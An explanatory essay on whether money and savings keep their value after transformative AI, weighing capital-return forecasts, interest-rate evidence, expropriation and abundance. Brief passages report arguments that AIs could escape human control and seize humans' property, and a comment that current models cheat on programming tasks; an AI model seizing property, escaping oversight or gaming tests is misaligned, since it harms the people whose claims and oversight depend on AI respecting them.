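# Whether money keeps its value after transformative AI, and what this means for saving

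## What decides whether a saved dollar keeps its value

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did, usually by doing nearly all the work that people do now. Most savings are financial claims, which are legal rights to future income or goods, such as cash, bonds or company shares. Capital includes both these claims and the productive things behind them, such as factories, data centres and software. Some people expect capital to earn enormous returns once machines replace labour. Others think that savings built up beforehand will be worth little, because there is a catastrophe, someone powerful takes them, or goods become so plentiful that nobody needs savings.

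The answer matters to households saving for retirement. It probably matters more to donors who hold money for making advanced AI less dangerous, since they must choose between investing it and spending it now on research or other work.

According to NDTV's *Would AGI Make Money Obsolete?*, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, warned on its website that investors might find it hard to tell "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine with roughly human ability across a wide range of tasks, and much of the debate about savings treats its arrival as the turning point. OpenAI also warned that investors could lose their money. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, later led a funding round that valued OpenAI at $300 billion.

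Valuations like that one are weak evidence that savings will keep their value. An investor choosing between OpenAI and a government bond can ignore any future in which money is useless, because both investments would be worthless. But someone choosing between saving and spending has to consider those futures, because they would still have benefited from a dollar spent today.

Elon Musk has gone much further than OpenAI. "Don't worry about squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years," he told a podcast audience in January 2026. "It won't matter." According to *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Musk expects AI to surpass the combined intelligence of all humans by 2030, and humanoid robots eventually to outnumber people. He thinks productivity would then rise so far that everyone could have whatever they want, regardless of their wages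 or savings. His advice therefore depends on that future arriving, as Nguyen (2026) makes clear in *World's richest man Elon Musk says saving for retirement will soon be 'irrelevant'*.

In June 2026, around the SpaceX share sale that made him the first trillionaire, Musk repeated his prediction that money "will stop being relevant at some point in the future". Rogelberg (2026), in *Despite his new trillionaire status, Elon Musk says money 'will stop being relevant'*, explains that robots would produce goods and services faster than the money supply grows, so prices would fall, and eventually the machines would run out of things to do for people. But falling prices are a reason to doubt Musk's conclusion, because they let each saved dollar buy more. Savings become pointless only if people also run out of things to want. Musk does not hold his own fortune in dollars. In the same interview,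 he described it as a percentage of some companies, whose value grows with the useful things they do.

The Daily Economy's *No, AI Won't Make Money Obsolete* responds to such predictions by arguing that some things will stay scarce. Cheap construction does not create more land in New York or Tokyo, and better software does not give a sought-after surgeon more hours in the day. Electricity and computing power will still run short when demand peaks. Rare originals may even gain value as AI produces many good substitutes. Without prices, scarce things would have to be allocated by queues, quotas or official orders. The essay's main argument is that people will still face uncertainty, so they will want insurance and credit and will need a common unit for those contracts.

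The argument gives good reason to think that some form of money will persist. But a society could go on using dollars after cancelling every bond issued before a certain date, which would leave the holders of those bonds with nothing.

### Three questions inside "will money matter?"

Much of the public disagreement comes from people answering different questions with the same words. At least three need separating:

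1. Will prices and money still exist?
2. Will anyone honour the claims that people hold today?
3. Will more money still buy anything the saver cares about?

Prices are likely to exist wherever many buyers and sellers trade, whether they are people or machines. The clearest exception is an economy in which a single government or AI system plans all production. Money has to survive for savings to keep their value, but its survival isn't enough, so a person can accept everything in The Daily Economy's reply and still believe that saving for life after AGI is a poor plan.

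Whether anyone honours existing claims depends heavily on the kind of claim. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* calls the slogan that money won't matter "most likely completely incorrect", but its "capital" includes factories and data centres as well as money. The owner of a data centre holds something that an AI economy uses directly. A bondholder has a promise of fixed payments, and a person with banknotes relies on a central bank to keep the notes' value steady. Of two savers who start with the same sum, one could do very well out of the transition while the other loses nearly everything.

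A claim's own terms can also limit what it pays, even if nobody seizes it. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains that OpenAI's old structure capped early investors' profits at 100 times the value of their original holding, and any profit above that would have gone back to the nonprofit that controlled the company. An investor who correctly foresaw a thousandfold gain would have collected a tenth of it. OpenAI has since removed the cap, and all its shareholders now hold ordinary equity. That change favoured investors, but the parties to a contract can also rewrite it to investors' disadvantage before the large profits arrive.

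The value of extra money depends on what the saver wants as well as on prices. A rich economy may supply food, shelter and good medical care nearly free, and a large portfolio would then add little for someone who wants nothing else. But growth does not produce more waterfront, so a saver who wants a particular house there still has to compete with other bidders. If every bidder's savings grow tenfold, the price of the house rises about tenfold too, and the saver can afford no more of it than before. A bidder who saved nothing is priced out. For goods in fixed supply, buying power depends on the saver's share of total wealth, so even a very high return can leave the saver no better off if other bidders earn it too.

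### A rule for comparing saving with spending

These considerations fit into one rule. Saving a dollar beats spending it when

(chance the claim survives) × (real growth multiple) × (usefulness of a later dollar) > 1.

The 1 on the right stands for the good a dollar does if its owner spends it today. The left side is the good the owner can expect from saving it.

The chance of survival is the probability that the saver can eventually use the claim. Human extinction brings it to zero, and so does expropriation, the loss of property to a state or some other powerful actor. The real growth multiple is how much the dollar grows by then, after inflation, if the claim survives. A multiple of 10 means that it buys ten times as many goods. The multiple could be very large if machines can replace workers, since capital would no longer lose value when there are too few people to use it. Trammell's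 example in *Capital in the 22nd Century* is hammers, which lose value when there are too few hands to use them. The last factor, the usefulness of a later dollar, is how much good one dollar does when its owner finally spends it, compared with one dollar spent today, and it falls as abundance grows.

If a saver gives the claim a 50% chance of surviving and expects it to grow tenfold if it does, the first two factors multiply to 5. Saving is then better only if a later dollar does more than one fifth (0.2) as much good as a present one. These figures and all the numbers below are illustrations, not forecasts. The table gives the break-even point for other combinations of survival chance and growth.

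| Chance the claim survives | Twofold growth | Tenfold growth | Hundredfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 5 | 1 | 0.1 |

Whether to save depends on the chance of keeping the claim, how much it grows, and how much good a later dollar does, so an argument about only one of these factors cannot settle the question. With a 10% chance of keeping the claim and hundredfold growth, saving is still better if a later dollar does more than a tenth of the good of a present one. Even when the claim is likely to survive and grow, there may be no reason to save if a later dollar does almost no good.

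The rule applies to one additional dollar, and the result can change as a household saves more. Its first thousand dollars of savings might keep it fed through a bad year, but another thousand would help far less if it already had a million.

When the future is uncertain, multiplying the separate averages of the rule's factors gives the wrong answer if the factors move together, as they almost certainly do with transformative AI.

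In a simple example, a saver faces two equally likely futures, and savings are certain to survive in both. In the slower one, a dollar doubles and each later dollar is 0.8 times as useful as a present one, so saving a dollar is worth 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 times as much as spending it now. In the faster one, a dollar grows twentyfold but each later dollar is 0.02 times as useful, so saving it is worth 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 times as much. The average is 1.0, so the saver should be indifferent between saving and spending.

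Averaging growth and usefulness separately across the two futures, then multiplying the averages, overstates the value of saving. Average growth is elevenfold and average usefulness is 0.41, so the product is about 4.5, which makes saving look more than four times as good as spending when the two are equal. The error comes from combining the fast future's enormous growth with the slow future's more useful dollars, although neither future has both. The two factors have a negative covariance, meaning that one tends to be low where the other is high.

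The remedy is to multiply the factors within each future, then average the results across futures, weighted by probability. The chance that savings survive should be one of those factors. If savings had only a 50% chance of surviving in the faster future, the yield in that future would fall from 0.4 to 0.2, the average would drop to 0.9, and spending would be the better choice. A forecast of huge returns is therefore incomplete without a description of the world that produces them, including who holds power and what money is still useful for.

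### Two kinds of saver

A household saves for its own use. Economists often assume that a household that spends twice as much gets half as much benefit from an extra dollar. Under this assumption, the value of savings depends mostly on how well the household would live without them.

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, describe a bad case in which AGI could generate immense output but take away many people's jobs, leaving those who entered the transition with little savings unable to support themselves. Musk's prediction is the good case, and it depends on someone sharing the gains. Ioana Marinescu, a University of Pennsylvania economist quoted by Rogelberg, worries that the people who benefit from AI will ask why they should pay for everyone else's problems. A British minister has said that his government is considering a basic income for workers whose jobs are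 exposed to AI, but he did not promise one.

As a rough example, suppose a family spends $60,000 a year today. In the bad case, its wages vanish and it lives on $15,000 of public support, so an extra dollar does four times as much good as it does now. In the good case, a generous universal income lets it live on the equivalent of $600,000, and an extra dollar does a tenth as much good. Suppose also that savings have a 50% chance of surviving in either case and do not grow. On average, a saved dollar then does 2 times as much good as a dollar spent today in the bad case and 0.05 times as much in the good case. If the two cases are equally likely, the overall average is just above 1, and nearly all of it comes from the bad case, in which Musk is wrong. A family that doubts anyone will look after it therefore has a reason to save even if it does not expect explosive returns.

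Many families have little room to act on this. In the Federal Reserve survey that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites, 55% of American adults had a rainy-day fund that would cover three months of expenses, and fewer than half could pay a $2,000 bill from savings. To save a dollar, these families must give up spending that matters a good deal to them now, and the rule already accounts for that sacrifice.

A donor with AI-risk funds saves in order to change how the transition goes, so each factor in the rule means something different for the donor than for a household. A household's choice doesn't affect the chance of survival, whereas the donor is trying to raise it. A grant that makes a catastrophe less likely also makes it more likely that everyone's savings survive, including the donor's. Any money the donor still has invested when a catastrophe comes will have done nothing to prevent it.

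Growth also works differently for a donor, who has a deadline. A household can hold its shares through the transition and spend the proceeds afterwards, but a donor who wants to influence how companies build and test powerful AI has to sell while those companies are still making the decisions. Suppose a fund triples by the eve of the transition and reaches twenty times its original size five years later. Only the tripling counts towards the donor's purpose, because a dollar that arrives after the important decisions may do no good. With a 90% chance of survival, waiting until the eve of the transition is better than giving today if a dollar given then does more than about 0.37 times as much good as a dollar given now.

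The donor's usefulness factor can also change while the donor's own circumstances stay the same. It depends on whether good projects are short of money and on how many other donors arrive with larger portfolios at the same time. It could rise above 1 if researchers later find better things to fund than anyone knows of today. Donors who agree about the danger still disagree about whether to invest or spend, partly because nobody knows when the deadline will come.

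## The case that capital will be worth far more

The economic case for saving depends mostly on how much an investment could grow after inflation. If machines come to do nearly all work, their owners may collect nearly all income, and a dollar invested in machines beforehand could multiply many times over.

The blogger L Rudolf L made an early version of the case in December 2024. He argued that talent is hard to buy today because gifted people are hard to identify and often care more about their work than their pay. Anyone who could afford the computing power could copy an AI as good as the best researcher, so money would buy results far more easily than it does now. Many readers treated the essay as a contribution to the debate about saving, but Rudolf later added a note saying he wasn't really interested in whether anyone should save. His main worry was that states which no longer need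 human workers will have less reason to care about humans.

Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel gave a much fuller economic argument in December 2025. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 claim that, without strong redistribution, the rich pull ever further ahead because they save more and earn higher returns. They think this claim was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

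### Why more capital has lowered its own return

Up to now, machines have needed people to run them. Each new machine adds a little less than the one before, because fewer workers are free to run it, and this lowers what everyone else's machines earn too. Workers gain, since firms with plenty of equipment compete to hire them. Trammell and Patel compare capital owners to owners of wells in a desert. Any one of them can earn more by digging another well, but if they all dig, water becomes so cheap that their combined income falls.

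Two simple economies show what changes when machines can replace workers. In both, labour (L) stays at 1 while capital (K) grows from 1 to 100, and firms pay for each according to what one more unit would add to output.

| Economy | Capital | Output | Added by one more unit of capital | Income of capital | Income of labour | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines need workers: KL/(K+L) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
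| | 100 | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 1% |
| Machines can replace workers: (√K+√L)² | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| | 100 | 121 | 1.1 | 110 | 11 | 91% |

If machines need workers, a hundredfold increase in capital does not quite double output. Wages nearly quadruple, and the owners' total income falls by 96%. If machines can replace workers, the same increase raises output thirtyfold, and most of the gain goes to owners. Wages also rise, from 2 to 11, but labour's share of income shrinks to 9%.

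In the economy with replaceable workers, one more unit of capital adds 1 + 1/√K to output. That return falls as capital accumulates, but because workers are easy to replace, it never drops below 1. Easy replacement doesn't raise the return, so the enormous returns that Trammell and Patel expect also depend on better technology, which would let robots and factories build more of themselves faster. They think interest rates in a fully automated economy will probably be many times higher than 5%.

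The historical half of their argument is well supported. Capital's share of income in rich countries has mostly stayed between 20% and 40%, and a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found that, at least in the United States, firms cannot easily replace workers with machines. The other half is a forecast of something that has not happened yet. Trammell told Patel in June 2026 that even in American computer and electronics manufacturing, capital earns only about half the value once the whole supply chain is counted, because people still do so much of the work earlier in the chain.

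### Which assets gain, and when their prices fall

Trammell and Patel expect the firms most exposed to AI to gain the most, especially startups built around it. Many of these firms are private. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. People with ordinary retirement accounts usually cannot invest in them directly, but they can get some exposure through public companies that own stakes in private ones, as Microsoft does in OpenAI.

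On this argument, ordinary houses are a poor investment, though they would still provide shelter. A cheap house plays no part in making chips, robots or energy, and the very rich will not bid for it as they might for a beautiful beach. Most of its price reflects an ageing building or closeness to other people, both of which Trammell and Patel expect to matter less. Land might do better, but it is often a small part of what a homeowner has paid for. The price of the median American house, $411,000, would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. This matters because the poorest half of Americans hold about half their wealth in real estate, and 42% of Americans owned no shares in 2022.

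Even the right assets can fall in price while they earn more. Buyers compare an asset's income with what they could earn elsewhere, so a higher interest rate makes the same income worth less today. A claim to $1 a year forever is worth $20 when the interest rate is 5%, because $20 in the bank would also earn $1 a year. At 20% it is worth only $5, and its yearly payment would have to quadruple to bring the price back to $20. Trammell and Patel predict that dividends from a broad share fund will rise, but they accept that share prices may fall.

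If a claim falls from $20 to $5, an owner who never needs to sell can reinvest each payment at 20%, but it would take between seven and eight years to get back to $20. Someone who had kept $20 in short-term deposits could buy four of the same claims straight after the fall. A donor who has to sell by a certain date could therefore be right about the coming boom and still lose money on the claim.

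The PHLX index of chip companies' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November 2026, the financial news site 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (December 2026). Investors were worried about financing and the returns on AI spending, according to Reuters in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026). The fall counts against savers relying on high returns in any given year, though it doesn't refute a forecast about full automation.

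A crash does not always undo the investment that came before it. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) describes how temporary optimism can fund enough machinery to move an economy to a permanently higher level of capital. If the correction comes early, the economy returns to its lower level, but if it comes late, the machinery remains and workers end up with higher wages even though share prices fall. People who bought shares at the peak would then have funded investment that mostly benefits others.

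Trammell and Patel also expect a growing share of wealth to go to foundations and charitable trusts, especially those that commit to spending slowly. American foundations generally have to spend at least 5% of their assets each year. One that earned 20% and spent 5% would grow by about 15% a year, while a family that squandered its fortune could never earn it back by working. The prediction assumes that property rights last and that governments keep the 5% minimum unchanged.

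### Human-made goods and obsolete machines

Three months after his essay with Patel, Trammell published *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026), which examines a weak point in the argument. People value some goods, such as concerts, partly because a human makes them. Machines can multiply while the number of humans stays roughly the same. Once machine-made goods are so plentiful that one more is nearly worthless, people might spend most of their money on human-made goods.

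His example gives a person's satisfaction as 10(1 − e⁻ᴷ) + (1 − e⁻ᴸ), where K is now the amount of machine-made goods and L the amount of human-made ones. Machine-made goods can add up to 10 to satisfaction, and human-made goods only up to 1. Yet if L stays at 1 while K rises from 1 to 10, the share of spending that goes to human work rises from 9% to 99%. The price of machine-made goods falls much faster than their quantity grows, so the machines' owners earn less. Savings would do poorly in such a world, although households would still have wages.

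Trammell doubts this will happen, mainly because people keep inventing new things to buy. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that everyone would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their income on singers. Instead, people came to want cars and smartphones. Human-made goods also take up time, and people at a concert give up time they could spend on machine-made entertainment. He concludes that the taste for human work will probably slow the decline in labour's share without reversing it.

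Alex Imas, who directs work on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, gives more weight to the taste for human-made things. He told Patel about an experiment in which people offered much more for a one-off art print when a person had made it than when AI had. When the print was one of 500, offers for the human-made version dropped sharply, while offers for the AI version stayed the same. Imas thinks many jobs could keep a valued human part, such as a doctor explaining a diagnosis after software has done everything else, but he stresses that nobody has data on what customers across the economy would pay for that human part. Trammell, in the same conversation, kept to his prediction but said it "could go either way".

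In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that capital's share of income may rise a long way, but argues that it doesn't follow that the share will reach 100%. He explains that people keep accumulating capital only while its return covers depreciation plus the return they require for waiting. AI hardware loses value quickly because next year's chips are better. If it loses 30% a year and savers want 3%, capital has to earn more than 33%, however much already exists.

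Adjusting the economy with replaceable workers shows how much this matters. If all its output is multiplied by 0.3, the floor under the return falls to 30%, which is below Albrecht's 33%. Accumulation then stops at 100 units of capital, where one more unit returns exactly 33%. Owners still collect 91% of all income, but they earn only 3% a year after depreciation. So capital can receive nearly all income while each saved dollar earns an ordinary return.

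Albrecht's hurdle may be too high for a world of continuing progress. Chips become obsolete because newer ones do more for the same money, which also makes each dollar of new investment more productive. His benchmark includes the loss on old machines but assumes the economy settles down as if the improvements had stopped. He is still right that a large capital share is poor evidence of large returns, and savers' income depends on returns.

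### What interest rates suggest

If investors expected explosive growth soon, it should already affect what they charge for loans. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, start from a standard formula:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the expected growth of consumption. ρ measures how much people prefer to have things now, including the chance that they won't be alive later, and σ measures how willing they are to let their spending vary from year to year. People who expect to be much richer save less or borrow more, because an extra dollar later will do little for them. People also save less if they expect to be dead by then. In both cases there are fewer lenders, so borrowers have to offer a higher rate.

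With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real interest rate of 2%. Growth of 30%, the paper's benchmark for transformative AI that goes well, gives 31%. If growth stayed at 1%, a 5% yearly chance of extinction would raise the rate to roughly 7%. Share prices are much harder to interpret than interest rates, because growth raises profits, higher interest rates make those profits worth less today, and extinction would wipe them out.

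The paper's evidence for a link between expected growth and real interest rates comes from inflation-linked bonds and professional forecasts from 89 countries. When forecasters raised their expectation of long-run growth by one percentage point, real rates typically rose by about half a point, with estimates ranging from 0.2 to 1. Growth expectations explained only a small part of the movement in rates. Extending the half-point estimate to 30% growth would imply a real rate of around 17%, but no country in the data has grown nearly that fast. The evidence for the link with extinction comes from studies of individuals. People in Malawi, for example, saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy.

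Actual rates are far below these levels. Halperin pointed out in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) that the American 30-year real rate was 2.75% at the end of March 2026. That was the highest in 20 to 25 years but within the historical range. With the settings above, a rate of 2.75% corresponds to growth of under 2% a year.

Bond investors may be right that neither explosive growth nor extinction is likely in the next couple of decades. Halperin leans toward this view, but notes that people in San Francisco have staked tens of billions of dollars on the opposite one. If bond investors are wrong, long-term bonds are a bad investment, because their prices will fall when interest rates rise, and borrowing at today's fixed rates is cheap.

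Low interest rates might also be compatible with expectations of fast growth. Nicholas Decker, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, argues that growth brings better goods as well as more of them. If a future dollar buys things that no amount of money can buy today, people have a reason to save more. People also save more when they are unsure how they will fare. Wachter and Wachter infer from the scale of AI investment that the average expectation is for long-run growth of about 7% a year, with a wide spread around it. In their model, this raises the safe interest rate by only about half a percentage point.

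Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, describes a different reason for households to save. He assumes that when AI replaces workers, each household gets a share of the AI labour in proportion to its wealth at that moment. Each household therefore wants to be richer than others when that happens. Owning capital helps with this and lending money does not, so borrowers must pay higher interest to compensate lenders. Saving and interest rates rise together, which we would not expect if the prospect of AI simply discouraged saving.

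In Maresca's baseline, the one-year interest rate starts at 9.85% if households accept AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra's timeline for transformative AI, and at 16.34% if they accept the timeline from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Without the race for AI labour, it would be about 3% in both cases. The 30-year rate is a little over 12% with the race, and 7.2% or 5.7% without it, depending on the timeline. Households begin by saving around 80% of output, which Maresca calls extreme, and because they all do the same, nobody ends up with a larger share of AI labour. Interest rates like these have not appeared, so if the model is roughly right, most people are not yet preparing for such a race.

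The most direct test of how investors react to AI news found the opposite. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied American government bonds around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around releases after which Metaculus forecasters predicted an earlier date for AGI.

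Under the standard formula, falling yields would mean that good news about AI made investors expect slower growth or worry less about extinction. Andrews and Farboodi cannot rule this out, but they also consider explanations in which investors expect faster growth and yields fall anyway. One such explanation comes from a later paper by Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In the paper's baseline, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate drops to near zero. Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher* explains that people who live on wages and cannot make risky investments expect to lose their income, so they buy safe assets. Maresca says his two papers describe the opposite extremes of what is theoretically possible.

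In the later model, the extra return on shares over safe assets grows from 6% to more than 20% a year, so shareholders do very well out of the transition. A worker with the same sum in a savings account earns almost nothing on it.

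## The case that savings will not carry over

High returns don't help savers if their financial claims no longer matter by the time the returns arrive. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo raised this objection in a reply to Rudolf's essay. He explained that when he and others say money won't matter after AGI, they mean that saving now to spend later is a bad plan, not that money will disappear. Rudolf thought this was probably correct, though not obvious. A student's blog post, *thoughts on the eve of agi* (2025), reduces Kokotajlo's case to two possibilities: AI ends up running the economy by command, or everyone becomes so rich that extra money hardly matters.

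His fuller list also includes humans losing control of AI. The AI would then decide what shares in a company were worth, which would probably be nothing, and the shareholders might be dead.

Savings would buy nothing in a command economy, because nothing would be for sale. Rudolf finds such an economy plausible but thinks it more likely that several powers will trade with one another.

Money could also survive but belong to different people. The people who control AI might tax and redistribute until everyone has much the same. Or they might build a less equal society where old fortunes don't matter and people prosper by staying on good terms with the leaders of the AI project. In either case, savers would end up no better off than people who saved nothing, and would have gained nothing from what they gave up to save.

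*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World Than The End Of Capitalism* is skeptical that benevolent AIs would equalize wealth on their own initiative. AI companies would have to tell their AIs to follow the AIs' own moral judgment, but it is always in a company's interest to have its AI follow the company. Elected governments can still tax the rich without relying on an AI's moral judgment, though, and a large fortune is a more obvious target than an ordinary pension.

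### Why would anyone honour the claims?

Trammell and Patel's forecast of ever-growing fortunes met this objection within days. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that their conclusion follows from their premises, but he lists four premises that they left unstated:

- The world goes on supporting human life.
- Humans remain the main owners of capital.
- Humans still control their investments, and choose sensibly, when machines can outthink them.
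- Everyone respects private property indefinitely, however much one person owns.

Mowshowitz cites several people who find the last of these bizarre. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for two decades, compares relying on human property law against a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card in crayon and waving it at the sea. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says property has not survived past changes of this size. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit calls faith in AI shares a second stage of denial that people reach after they stop believing their work will always be valuable. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson finds it odd that AI could become so capable and still be controlled by humans under the property laws of 2025.

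These remarks rest on an argument about leverage. A government that seizes factories today needs workers, who may leave or stop trying, and soldiers, who have families and savings of their own. Full automation removes both checks. People living on dividends would contribute neither work nor defence, so their claims would last only as long as whoever controlled the machines chose to honour them. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the online companion to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, imagines a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. The humans living there would predictably take over, though it would be hard to say when.

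Mowshowitz also describes how human owners could end up with a shrinking share of the world's wealth without any theft. AIs can hardly do business unless they can own things, and once they can, those that invest best will grow richer faster than everyone else. A saver whose holdings grow tenfold can still buy ten times as much, whatever the AIs own, but a group with a tiny share of the world's wealth and no useful work has little means of defending its property. Mowshowitz expects AIs eventually to take that property while respecting one another's.

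Guive Assadi, who works at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers, argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AIs would refrain from seizing people's property. His example is Alaska, where property is worth about a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could amend the constitution and divide it among themselves, but he argues that they don't because every other owner would then fear being next, and people who expect to lose what they earn stop working and investing. AIs with property of their own would have the same fear, so he wants to let them earn wages and own things.

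In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), the interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that Alaskans are much like other Americans and do useful work, whereas AIs in an automated economy could take from everyone who is useless and leave everyone else alone. Assadi answered that today's best AI will also be obsolete one day, so it will want a rule that protects the retired. Filan suspects that AIs could be upgraded in ways that humans can't, in which case they needn't expect to retire.

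The companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book answers, more damagingly, that an AI could watch another AI take from humans without seeing a threat to itself, just as people who see a farmer take eggs from a hen don't conclude that he will rob his neighbours. AIs might also be able to inspect one another's minds, and would then not need to judge each other's honesty by how they treat humans. The weakest part of Assadi's argument is its assumption that AIs would see a theft from humans as a threat to themselves. His remedy of letting AIs own property would also cost some savers dearly, because the AIs would no longer be property themselves and AI companies would lose assets that their shareholders are paying for now. Assadi compares this to the abolition of slavery, which ended one kind of ownership and left the others intact.

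Existing claims might survive simply because nobody abolishes them. A commenter on *on owning galaxies* thinks that if people survive the transition, it may be because AIs roughly follow their developers' published rules, including obeying the law. Governments and business leaders would then ask these AIs for advice, and most of those leaders are rich and don't want to overturn the system. Others replied that new elites often push old ones aside when technology changes, and that current models already break their rules by cheating on programming tasks. The commenter conceded that today's models are only partly aligned. The argument is therefore a reason to think property is more likely to survive if humans keep control, but it is little evidence that they will.

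Trammell and Patel's essay explores what follows if capital comes to drive growth, without trying to account for every other effect of AGI. It does discuss what happens when workers lose their leverage, and argues that power can come from the ability to destroy as well as from being needed for production. AI may spread that ability widely, for example by making biological weapons easier to build. Trammell and Patel think a society could, "with some imagination", leave enough power in many hands to give people a say in its laws, though they don't propose that citizens blackmail the rich with viruses. They think keeping that power will take deliberate effort, just as people started going to the gym when work stopped keeping them fit.

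Trammell and Ho, writing for the research group Epoch AI, rank proposals for sharing AI wealth by how much control they give people over the capital itself:

| Proposal | What citizens control |
|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Their votes for the governments that tax and regulate companies |
| State-owned investment fund | The same, plus the state's votes as a shareholder, even if a company moves abroad |
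| Shares given to each citizen | Their own votes and dividends, without the state in between |
| Shares plus "kill switches" | Particular machines, which each owner could redirect, shut down or destroy |

With kill switches, people could withdraw their machines as strikers withdraw their labour. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea might sound cartoonish and could be very dangerous if done badly, and they use it mainly to show what physical control would mean. They also warn against fatalism, since rich countries already support many elderly and disabled people whose work is not in demand. This is evidence that people can keep receiving transfers when their work is no longer needed, though the support may depend on the fact that pensioners can vote and most workers expect to become pensioners. An index fund in an ordinary brokerage account gives its owner a legal claim but no physical control,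 so the owner depends entirely on courts and companies continuing to recognise that claim.

### What past expropriations show

After taking power in Russia in 1917, the Bolsheviks confiscated almost all the country's land and factories and took steps towards abolishing money. Assadi told Filan that industrial output then fell by 80%, urban wages by about two-thirds and the grain harvest by 40%, while Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60% of their people. Civil war caused part of the collapse, but Assadi is right that the new government did itself enormous harm.

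He takes this as a reason for AIs to leave property alone. A saver could draw a gloomier lesson, because Russia's owners lost their property even though taking it was ruinous. The deterrent would also be weaker in an automated economy, where machines don't stop working when their owner changes. Trammell and Patel argue similarly for taxing capital heavily, since nobody would need to keep a large share of their earnings as an incentive to work hard. Mowshowitz disagrees, arguing that robots might work just as hard under a high tax, but whoever directs them would have them do different things.

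Owners' one remaining defence would be to move their capital. In Trammell and Patel's example, an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, one country raises its taxes, and all new investment goes to the other. The low-tax country has twice as much capital as the high-tax one after about a decade if the return is 5%, and within a year if it is 100%. Governments competing for investment would therefore find it harder to tax capital. But moving capital abroad would not protect owners from a worldwide tax, or from an AI that controls every country.

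A yearly rate of expropriation implies a chance that savings will last through a retirement plan. For example, a 1% yearly chance of losing everything leaves a 74% chance of still having savings after 30 years, and a 2% chance leaves 55%. But there are good reasons not to apply a rate estimated from history to transformative AI. Past owners lived in economies that needed human workers and soldiers, and even the Bolsheviks controlled only one country, so investments elsewhere could survive them.

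A yearly rate also spreads the risk evenly, though most of it may come at once. A 30% chance of losing everything during the transition equals a yearly risk of about 1.8% over 20 years. But a saver who spends the money in year 10, before the transition, avoids the transition risk entirely, while the yearly rate would still count ten years of risk.

A 30% risk of expropriation is not enough to defeat the case for saving if savings double or triple in the futures where they survive. The objection holds only if expropriation is very likely or surviving savings will be of little use.

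### When everyone is rich

Kokotajlo thinks people may one day be able to buy planets for the price of a house today. Moving from a cheap apartment to a good house makes a real difference to someone's life, but he points out that owning a whole planet is not much better than owning half of one.

Logarithmic utility is the formal name for the assumption that doubling a person's spending halves the benefit of an extra dollar. For someone who spends c, one more dollar adds 1/c. Suppose a saver would become 100 times richer even without savings, because the gains from AI are widely shared. A later dollar is then worth 1/100 as much to that saver as a present one. If savings also grow a hundredfold, saving a dollar gives

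100 × 1/100 = 1,

which is exactly what spending it now would have given. Any chance of losing the money tips the balance towards spending. The size of the return matters less than whether it beats the growth in the saver's own standard of living.

The break-even return depends heavily on how quickly extra money loses its value. If an extra dollar adds 1/c² instead, the saver needs a ten-thousandfold return to break even. If it adds 1/√c, tenfold is enough. New products lower the required return because they give rich people something worth buying. For example, someone who could buy more years of healthy life might want money almost without limit. A commenter on *agi cannot be predicted from real interest rates* thinks new goods have historically softened the fall in the value of extra spending considerably, but have not reversed it.

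*Open Thread 415*, from the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that people could live well without savings after transformative AI. If the economy and the stock market grew a hundredfold, $25,000 in shares today would become $2.5 million. In that economy, a person with no shares could live as well as now if charity and government together redistributed 1% of wealth. Americans already redistribute about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government. On this view, a well-off person who turns a six-figure fortune into an eight-figure one before the transition gains little except pride.

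The same arithmetic favours saving if wages vanish and nobody shares the gains. An extra dollar did four times as much good for the family after its spending fell from $60,000 a year to $15,000. If savings kept their value in that future and were worthless in every other, saving would still be worthwhile as long as that future had a more than 25% chance of happening. If savings had only an even chance of keeping their value in that future, its probability would have to be above 50%.

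A society that lets its unemployed go hungry could still protect their savings for selfish reasons. Large owners need courts to settle disputes with each other, and the same laws can protect a small shareholder. But savings are poor insurance in a world where only friendship with the rulers counts. Rudolf advises people who aren't trying to influence AI to put social connections ahead of money, partly because connections would still help in such a world.

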